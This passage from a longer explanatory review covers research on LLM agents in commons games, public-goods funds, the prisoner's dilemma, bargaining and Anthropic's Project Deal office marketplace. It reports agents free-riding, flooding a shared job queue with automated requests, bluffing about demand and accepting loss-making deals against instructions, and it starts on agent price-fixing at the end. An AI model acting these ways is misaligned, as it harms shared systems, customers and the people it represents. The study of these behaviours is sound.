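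Slight overfishing can empty the lake within months. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each gets 32 tons, compared with 120 from a year of fishing at 10 tons a month. Even if only one agent takes 12 tons and the other four take 10, the lake is empty in the fifth month unless somebody cuts back.

Restraint is also in each agent's own interest if the others show it too. An agent that takes 60 tons in the first month, while the others take 10 each, ends up with half of what it could have caught over the year.

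Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three equivalent games, about fishing, pastures and river pollution. GPT-4o kept the shared resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

When the researchers then removed the discussions for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations in the original runs, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount, though nothing enforced these limits. Talk can still help here because patient agents all want some limit and have to agree on a number.

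Many of the failures look more like miscalculation than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. A model's score on this test predicted most of the variation in how long its group survived. Groups survived four months longer on average when each agent's memory included one added sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the arithmetic would probably be much easier for current ones.

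### Paying into a common fund

Better arithmetic does not always favour cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by a group that overlaps with the GovSim team, describes a game in which seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it pays in. Each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, although this leaves the group as a whole worse off.

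Each round, before contributing, the agents choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. Members of the sanctioning group get 20 extra tokens, and each one they spend either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 away. A free rider saves about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If the other six members each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18, more than it saved. But every member would prefer somebody else to spend the tokens on punishment.

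The table shows each model's average contribution and how often its agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
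| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The researchers based the game on a 2006 experiment in which human participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Those participants punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often.

The prompts gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini chose to maximise its own payoff. It explained one decision to contribute nothing by saying that its group could not enforce cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B justified a full contribution by arguing that a larger fund would raise its own payoff. Each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so this argument is wrong unless rewards from other members make up the difference. Some of the cooperation in this game may therefore come from errors that agents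 better at calculating payoffs would avoid. In the lake game, where restraint can benefit each agent in the long run, being better at calculating payoffs should help agents cooperate.

The evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from one run, while the other models had five. o3-mini also contributed more at medium effort than at low effort, with no free-riding.

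Newer models nearly always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round dilemmas but often cooperated in Han and colleagues' ten-round game. Newer models therefore do not all free-ride as o1-mini did, although neither experiment repeated the common-fund game, and a firm cannot infer from a model's reasoning ability whether it will cooperate.

### Stakes and languages

When Han and colleagues scaled every payoff up or down, each of their five models reacted differently. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across ten payoff scales.

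| Model | Lowest | Highest | As payoffs grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Dips, then recovers |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rises, then levels off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stays high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Falls slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rises steeply |

The largest changes in cooperation occurred among the smallest payoffs, many of which were fractions. Between the original payoffs and payoffs a thousand times larger, the models showed no consistent pattern, so these results do not mean that models cooperate more when more is at stake. People usually respond modestly to higher stakes, and their responses tend to run in one direction. Han and colleagues consider the possible explanation that models process fractions differently because such payoffs are rare in their training text, but the experiment could not test this.

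Cooperation also depended on the language of the prompt. The language that produced the most cooperation differed between models, and within each model the effect of payoff size varied between languages by a factor of about two. Because the models often moved in opposite directions, their combined average changed by only 15 percentage points across the ten scales, so it does not describe any single model well. The wording error in the Arabic and Chinese prompts may explain part of the differences between languages.

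Han and colleagues also found that each of the five models' next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. Four models were at least somewhat more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, while Qwen3 was more likely to cooperate after its partner had defected.

This matters for the repeated-game condition, which assumes that a defection brings punishment. In the records example, an agent gains 1 point at once by defecting and loses 2 points whenever its partner defects instead of cooperating. Suppose a defection lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by r and has no later effect. The expected loss is then 2δr. With δ at 0.8, cooperating scores at least as well as defecting only if r is at least 0.625. If the partner also tends to repeat its own moves, the punishment lasts longer and a smaller r is enough. But against a partner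 like Qwen3, which responds to defection by cooperating more, defecting scores higher at any value of δ.

### Free messages

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for non-binding messages that do not directly affect payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested its effect on four small models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Copies of each model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, with the same payoffs presented in six contexts, such as business or international relations. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move.

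Agents changed their move from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reduction was about 46 percentage points. With messages, agents also cooperated more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game, and earned 0.4 to 1.0 points more per round in games whose payoffs ran from 0 to 5.

These effects are large partly because two of the models played oddly without messages. Qwen and Granite changed their move more than 90% of the time, even in a game called Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other agent does. In nearly all the Qwen pairs in that game, both agents switched every round, usually cooperating together and then defecting together. No strategy explains this, but a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would. Lorè and colleagues did not test for such a tendency. In Gemma and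 Falcon, which switched less to begin with, messages reduced switching by only 15 and 8 percentage points.

The researchers also replayed earlier games with altered messages to test whether the content mattered. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points compared with no message. Unrelated filler text reduced it by 7 points, but the same kind of filler presented as the partner's message increased it by 8 points. Qwen therefore responded both to what the message said and to who seemed to have sent it. The latest message alone had much less effect on the other three models.

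The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last move. When the partner had just cooperated, Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher after a self-interested message than after one about mutual benefit. When the partner had just defected, it was 24 points lower. Messages backfired in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and context, with agents switching more often when they could talk. All five were set among friends or teammates. Lorè and colleagues did not test larger models or reasoning models, which may not tend to alternate.

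### Copies that fail together

Steadier play does not help if every agent adopts the same bad strategy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate. They all adopted the same strategy and then defected in the same round, which sharply reduced their total reward.

In the records example, a defector gets 3 points only if its partner cooperates. Two copies that always make the same choice can never reach that outcome, so each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. But an agent that treats its partner's move as fixed will conclude that defecting is better, and so will its copy.

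Anthropic reports a similar failure in a more practical setting. It asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Requesting more often helps an agent as long as the others hold back, but when all of them did it, they used up the capacity they were competing for.

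People also flood queues, but rarely all in the same way at the same moment. Anthropic argues that agents behave alike when they have the same model and similar instructions and surrounding software, even when they have many options. In one of its programming experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their code branch.

Suppose ten agents share a queue that can handle five aggressive users, and each agent has a 20% chance of becoming aggressive. If they decide independently, six or more become aggressive about 0.6% of the time. If they are perfect copies in identical situations, all ten become aggressive 20% of the time. The average number of aggressive agents is two in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference. Real agents fall between these extremes because their histories differ.

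Similarity helps when agents only need to pick the same option, as in some of Cobben and colleagues' stories, but agents in a queue have to act at different times. Computer networks handle this by having each device wait a random time before it tries again, and a firm could build the same rule into its queue. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the underlying model's tendency to collaborate. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma defected together even though they could communicate.

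### Unfamiliar partners

Most of these experiments pair a model with copies of itself, but a purchasing agent will also meet agents that run on other models and follow other instructions. Piatti and colleagues ran a small test of this in GovSim. They gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a fishing norm, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half. The group sometimes persuaded the newcomer to take less, but not reliably.

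*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Contestants designed agents for five simulated settings, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers for collective action. They wrote only the software around the language model, such as the agent's memory and the way it processed what it observed. They could not choose the model itself, so nobody could win by paying for a better one.

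Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Some partners always helped, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only if the agent did. In one version of each test, copies of the contestant's agent formed the majority, which showed whether they kept cooperating with a few outsiders present. In the other version, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved.

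The agents' cooperative skill carried over only partly to new partners. Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Similarly, in GovSim, four cooperative agents often failed to restrain a fifth. Both experiments used 2024 models, and newer models may be better at persuasion.

Smith and colleagues also designed every scenario in the contest so that an agent did well only by finding gains for everyone involved. A high score therefore does not measure whether an agent can recognise when it should refuse to cooperate, which a firm also needs, for example when a competitor's agent proposes a common price.

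### Whether models recognise the games

Critics can object that models were trained on thousands of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, so their choices may reflect knowledge of game theory more than any tendency to cooperate. Lorè and colleagues left out the game's name, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a model can still recognise the payoffs. Han and colleagues even kept the textbook story of a criminal interrogation.

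Some of the evidence supports the critics. In the common-fund game, agents whose cooperation declined over time cited equilibrium strategies far more often than those whose cooperation grew. The models in Cobben and colleagues' study also defected more when they saw only payoffs than when they read a story. But o1-mini still tended to withhold contributions when the common-fund game was presented as a story, so textbook wording cannot be the whole explanation.

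Reciting textbook answers would not explain the strangest results either. Grok's cooperation rate changed with the payoff scale, which does not affect the textbook answer, and switching between cooperation and defection in Harmony is not a textbook strategy. These models may have recognised the games, but they did not consistently play the standard solution.

The objection is strongest against using cooperation rates from payoff-table games to predict how a deployed agent will behave, because that agent will see orders, invoices and messages instead. It is much weaker against the job-queue experiment, where the agents had a practical task and no payoff table but still overwhelmed the system they all needed.

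## Supply-chain and office-marketplace bargaining

A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent usually haggle by exchanging offers until one side accepts or gives up. In the earlier example, a part cost the seller $60 and was worth $100 to the buyer, so splitting the $40 surplus evenly put the price at $80. That calculation left out how the two sides reach a price and what they lose by taking a long time.

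### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, the buyer and the seller take turns proposing a price. The other side either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. There is no last round, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by the discount factor δ.

Suppose both sides are equally patient, and let x be the share of the surplus that a proposer can get. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, when it can get x. Because this comes a round later, it is worth only δx now. The current proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps the rest:

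x = 1 − δx, which gives **x = 1/(1 + δ)**

When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the surplus, so the price of the part is $78.95 if the buyer opens and $81.05 if the seller does. When δ is 0.5, the first proposer gets two-thirds, because the other side loses more by waiting. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches the even split given by Nash's solution.

The more patient side does better. If the buyer makes the first offer, its share of the surplus is (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_Bδ_S), where δ_B and δ_S are the buyer's and seller's discount factors. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 gets 94% of the surplus if it makes the first offer and 84% if the seller does.

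The players in Rubinstein's bargaining model agree in the first round, since each can work out what the other will accept. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the $40 surplus would be worth only $36 in the second round and $32.40 in the third. For any split they could reach in the third round, some first-round split would have left both better off.

### What private information costs

Rubinstein's players also know each other's figures. When those figures are private, each side has a reason to misstate its own, so the two sometimes miss a deal that would have helped both.

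Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied bargaining in which both sides have private information and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They proved in 1983 that no procedure then achieves every worthwhile trade in equilibrium, unless an outsider subsidises it or one side takes part expecting to lose. The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed bids, because any equilibrium of any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides honestly tell a neutral program what the deal is worth to them, and the program sets the terms.

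Suppose such a program orders a trade whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost. It can make honest reporting the best strategy for both sides by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, because neither side can then improve its own price by lying. But if the value is $80 and the cost is $50, the buyer pays $50, the seller receives $80, and someone else has to supply the missing $30. Any other scheme that achieves the same trades without making anyone expect a loss needs at least as large a subsidy on average.

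Without a subsidy, the parties have to give up some worthwhile trades. Suppose the value and the cost are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in units of $100. The best feasible procedure achieves a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A positive gap of size d has density 1 − d, so the average gain per negotiation is:

- with every worthwhile trade: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6, or $16.67
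- with only the gaps of at least 1/4: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64, or $14.06

The best procedure therefore achieves 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain. It misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the smallest gains.

A simple sealed-bid procedure can reach this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, with prices in hundreds of dollars, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer who values the part at $80 then bids $61.67, a seller whose cost is $50 asks for $58.33, and they trade at $60. If the buyer values the part at $60, it bids $48.33, which is below the asking price, so there is no deal, although both could have gained from a price of $55. A firm should therefore not treat every failed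 negotiation as a mistake by its agent.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bargain over 600 product listings. Every pairing of models bargained over every listing in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew its own price limit but not the other's. In a third of the listings the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right outcome was no deal.

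The best performer opened far from its limit and conceded in measured steps. It got the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst on both counts as a buyer. So these models differed enough in skill that one could get better prices and also close more deals, even though the theorem implies that two well-matched bargainers will lose some deals by holding out.

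The conflict between winning a larger share of the surplus and closing more deals did appear when Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. Imitating good examples roughly doubled the models' share but lowered the number of deals. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own results, raised the number of deals again but reduced the gains. The researchers attribute this to their reward scheme, which could not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance.

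### A wholesale contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a contract closer to what a purchasing department handles. A manufacturer makes goods for 30 each, and a retailer will sell them for 60. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the manufacturer considers both equally likely. An accepted offer is final and a failed negotiation leaves both with zero, so neither agent can break a contract or harm the other by refusing to agree.

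Unsold goods are worthless, so an extra unit, which costs 30 and sells for 60, is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is at least one-half. The best order is 80 units when demand is high, for a total gain of about 2,160, and 40 units when demand is low, for a total gain of about 960. A deal is therefore always worthwhile, and both sides know the seller's cost, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule out full efficiency here.

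Because the seller can't see demand, the buyer still sometimes has a reason to bluff by claiming that demand is low. If the two sides split the gain evenly, a seller that believes demand is low will supply 40 units for 1,680. A buyer with high demand could sell all 40 for 2,400 and make 720, but it would make 1,080 by admitting to high demand and ordering 80. If buyers get only 13% of the gain, the high-demand buyer makes about 280 by being honest and about 360 by bluffing. With these figures, bluffing is more profitable whenever the buyer's share is below about 20%.

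Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, an equilibrium in which each party also updates its beliefs from what the other does. In this equilibrium, when the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the two settle at once. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

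The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts gave both agents the payoff formulas, the probabilities and both sides' discount factors, but no advice on strategy. The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself, and 98.9% of these ended in agreement. The table shows the share of the greatest possible surplus the agents achieved, before and after discounting for delay.

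| Model tier | Surplus before discounting | Rounds | Surplus after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | – |

The flagship models found better contracts than the baseline models but took longer, so discounting removed their advantage. The clearest example is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds, the most of any model. It achieved 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but 50.8% after, the lowest of the nine models.

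Delay wasted 21% of the possible surplus when both discount factors were 0.9, and 34% when the buyer's was 0.4. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 loses 60% of a deal's value with each round, yet the average negotiation shortened only from 3.39 rounds to 2.63.

Liang and Xu link the extra rounds to the sellers' opening offers. Sellers that opened proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best orders for high and low demand. Buyers that opened came close to the best order in each case, averaging 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. But the sellers' offers can be only part of the explanation, because negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99). Much of the delay must come from haggling over the payment.

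The agents recognised that a buyer might bluff. According to Liang and Xu's classification of their reasoning, high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in about 14% of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers hardly ever imitated high-demand ones. Buyers bluffed least when they were impatient, although in theory that is when they have the most reason to bluff.

Liang and Xu call the discounted figures a stress test, and the 21–34% loss is not an estimate of what a firm would lose. Two language models can complete a round in seconds, and a purchasing department that has days to place an order loses nothing by waiting for a fourth offer. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, efficiency stayed about the same and the average number of rounds rose to 4.02. Delay would cause a real loss if each round had to wait for a manager's approval, or if the firm needed the goods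 urgently.

### Deals that lose money

Every prompt told the agent to reject any offer that would lose it money. The flagship models always obeyed when they bargained with their own copies. In 1,440 negotiations between different flagships, only three deals lost either party money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Among the baseline models, at least one party lost money in 36.2% of deals between copies of GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% of those between copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only reasoning model of the three, but the other two are also the oldest models in the study, so the effect of reasoning cannot be separated from that of age.

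In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. The seller can check a deal for a loss more easily, because it only has to multiply the quantity by 30 and compare the result with the payment, while the buyer has to work out its expected sales when demand is uncertain.

Loss-making deals barely reduce the total surplus, because most of what one party loses goes to the other. They account for about 0.5 of the 4.6 percentage points by which the agents fell short of the maximum. A firm that judged its agent by total surplus would therefore miss these deals, though a few lines of code could calculate the expected profit on each contract and block any contract with an expected loss. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents a written procedure for checking offers and found few violations with 2025 models. The worst case was GPT-4.1 as a seller, which sold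 below its limit in 2.3% of the negotiations where no profitable deal was possible.

### Who gets the surplus

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the split depended on which company's model each side used. When models bargained with their own copies, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu also had the three companies' flagship models bargain with each other, and the table shows the buyer's share for both sets of pairings.

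| Buyer's model | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini 3 Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

In Liang and Xu's table, Qwen3-Max gets the largest share of any buyer whichever model is selling, and keeps the smallest share of any seller whichever model is buying. This supports a simpler reading than their conclusion that bargaining power depends on the counterparty: the largest variation is in how well a model does in each role. Liang and Xu also call Gemini the strongest model in mixed pairings, but its average as a buyer in those pairings is higher than Qwen's only because Gemini faced Qwen, the weakest seller, while Qwen's matches with itself did not count.

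The buyer's and seller's prompts also differed, so the shares apply to these models under these prompts and could change with different wording or formats. When Liang and Xu allowed numerical offers but no messages, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% when GPT-5-mini bargained with a copy of itself, but five of the nine models showed no detectable change. The overall agreement rate fell slightly, to 96.4%, so messages seem to have helped the models reach agreement a little more often.

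Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% from a GPT-5.2 seller, and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% from a GPT-5-mini seller. But Qwen3-Max was a weak seller, so a firm cannot choose a bargaining agent by general ability alone.

The stated discount factors affected the split more than the choice of model did. In equilibrium, the buyer should get about 13% when it is impatient and the seller is patient, and about 91% when the positions are reversed. The agents' results changed in the same direction but by much less, with the buyer getting 40% in the first case and 71% in the second. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience. However, all the factors together explain only about 15% of the total variation, so individual negotiations remain hard to predict.

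An agent's patience is a number in its prompt, so a firm could state one that differs from its own. Liang and Xu calculated that if the seller's true discount factor had been 0.7, seven of the nine models would have earned more on average as sellers with a stated factor of 0.9. Like the fixed spending limit of Schelling's buyer, this tactic depends on the other side believing it. In the experiment, both agents were told both discount factors, so neither had reason to doubt the other's, but a real supplier would. Understating patience also helped some buyers. With a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt made them less patient, the opposite of what Rubinstein's model predicts.

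### Choosing which agent to send

If the best model depends on the other firm's choice, picking a model is a game between the two firms. In the table above, a buyer does best with Qwen3-Max whatever the seller uses. A seller that expects this keeps 41% with GPT-5.2, 39% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with Qwen3-Max, so it picks GPT-5.2. Neither firm would then gain by switching models on its own, although the two-point difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

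Researchers call this a meta-game because each move is the choice of a strategy for another game. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues estimated a meta-game for agents that divide items each side values differently. They compared nine language-model variants with agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that follow simple rules.

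Finding the equilibrium matters because an agent's average score against all opponents can mislead. An agent that refuses every concession will score well if most of its opponents give in. Once other firms adopt the same approach, negotiations fail and the advantage disappears. The equilibrium analysis measures an agent's results against the opponents that firms would keep using.

Smithline and colleagues then measured regret (how much a party could gain by switching to a better agent), the parties' total gain, and whether either party would prefer the other's items to its own. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of total gain and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid rule called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More detailed strategic advice in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes. These models are now old, but the method can be applied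 to newer ones. The result for Tough is a reason to test an agent against an unyielding opponent as well as against copies of itself.

### The same total from different trades

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared language models with people and a purpose-built program in a chip-trading game. The game has three players, who each start with ten chips of every colour, and there are two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player's values for the other colours are private and lie between $0.10 and $1.00. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first can trade it for the second's green chip, and they gain $0.30 and $0.40 respectively.

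The players take turns proposing a trade, three times each. In the human version, 216 people played two games each, in groups of three, for real money. The researchers then repeated the games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for the other players' possible values, rules out any values that conflict with the trades they accept or reject, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

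With three colours, the GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the greatest possible total gain and the human groups 59%, so by this measure GPT-4o is a good substitute for a person. Across the versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45% and the Bayesian agents 74–80%.

However, people and GPT-4o traded differently to reach their similar totals. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often rejected these offers. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it requested, sometimes five for one. The other GPT-4o agents usually accepted these proposals, which brought the proposer little gain and sometimes a loss. The models also committed their chips early and then could not take better offers later.

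A group loses nothing through generosity when every member is equally generous, because each agent receives the concessions that the others make. A GPT-4o agent that traded with tougher partners would give away value without getting it back. Qian and colleagues never mixed the types of player, so their group totals don't measure this loss. Smithline and colleagues tested different agents against each other and found GPT-4o hard to exploit, but they used a different game and different prompts, so it is unclear how badly a GPT-4o agent would have done among tougher chip traders.

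The Bayesian agents' lead also depends partly on who their trading partners were. They asked for more chips than they offered and were often rejected. Each agent assumes that its partners will accept any trade that brings them some immediate gain, which was true here because its partners were also Bayesian agents. People often refuse offers that seem unfair, even if they would gain slightly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off game with fixed values suits the Bayesian agents, and that repeated rejections could be a disadvantage where reputation matters.

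### Agents that trade for office staff

Apart from the human chip traders' bonuses, the experiments described so far used invented goods or simulated buyers and sellers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold things that people owned. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack. The agents could not consult the employees once trading began.

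Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know which version was real until the end. The real one was an all-Opus market with more than 500 listed items, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

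In the mixed markets, participants did worse when a weaker agent represented them. They completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

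Anthropic estimated these gaps from all 782 deals across the four markets, adjusting for the item and the market. The company notes that the deals were not random. If Opus agents were better at finding promising partners, the estimates may overstate how much better they haggled. A higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense, so only the extra deals suggest that stronger agents created more value overall.

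Other studies disagree about whether better models bargain better. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, reports that more capable agents raised the joint total and also took more from weaker opponents. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help it. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four models with human negotiators and found that better models did not bargain better. The models opened at extreme prices whether or not they were in a strong position. The two studies used different games, and four models is a small sample for establishing a trend. Liang and Xu's results may reconcile the findings, since greater ability helped within OpenAI's range but Alibaba's flagship was still the weakest seller.

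### Whether people notice a weaker agent

After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

An average fairness rating near 4 does not by itself show that people thought most deals were fair, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out on a two-sided scale. Participants also ranked their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, the data are compatible with no preference, but also with a true figure of more than three-quarters in favour of Opus. The survey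 therefore found no clear evidence that people noticed a difference, but it does not rule out that they did.

They could still easily have missed it. A seller who receives $38 for a broken bike cannot know that another agent would have got $65 unless somebody runs the negotiation twice. A firm that uses only one agent has the same problem, and would have to repeat some negotiations in simulation with a different model to find out how much better its deals could have been.

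### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, and others wanted theirs to open with low offers and negotiate hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the aggressive instructions. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions sold their items for about $6 more, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, the $6 difference was no longer significant.

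The agents did follow their instructions. One participant asked for the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and his agent kept it up throughout. A more likely explanation is that a tough tone changes the messages without changing the offers much, whereas a number such as an asking price changes the offers directly. Liang and Xu's stated discount factors fit this explanation, since they had a large effect on the split. But the participants chose their own instructions, and the sellers who wanted tough agents may have owned more valuable things. Anthropic also notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people wrote their prompts affected how well their agents did.

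The interviews left other gaps. One agent bought its principal exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Bargaining theory assumes each party knows its own valuation, but an agent has only what its principal has told it, and a short interview won't cover everything.

The sample and setup limit how far these results apply to business. The 69 participants were volunteers from a company that develops AI models, and only 52 finished the survey. They spent money from their employer, mostly on cheap items, and the people on the other side of each deal were colleagues they would meet to hand over the goods. Both models came from the same developer. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive, and no agent acted for someone whose profits depended on getting the better of the others.

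## Vending-machine sellers that fix prices and break agreements

When agents run competing shops, each shop can win customers by charging less than the others, but all the shops earn more if prices stay high. An agreement to keep prices high harms customers, whereas other kinds of collusion can harm the agents' own organisation.

### How patient a price-fixer has to be

Suppose three vending machines stand side by side and sell the same bottled water, which costs each seller $1.50 a bottle. Customers buy 30 bottles a day from the cheapest machine, or split evenly if prices are equal. If the sellers set prices only once, each has a reason to undercut any shared price clearly above cost by a cent, so they end up selling at about cost and earning almost nothing. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

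If the sellers meet every day, they can agree on a minimum price of $2.15. Each then earns $6.50 a day by selling 10 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 30 bottles and earns $19.20 that day. But if the other two respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more.

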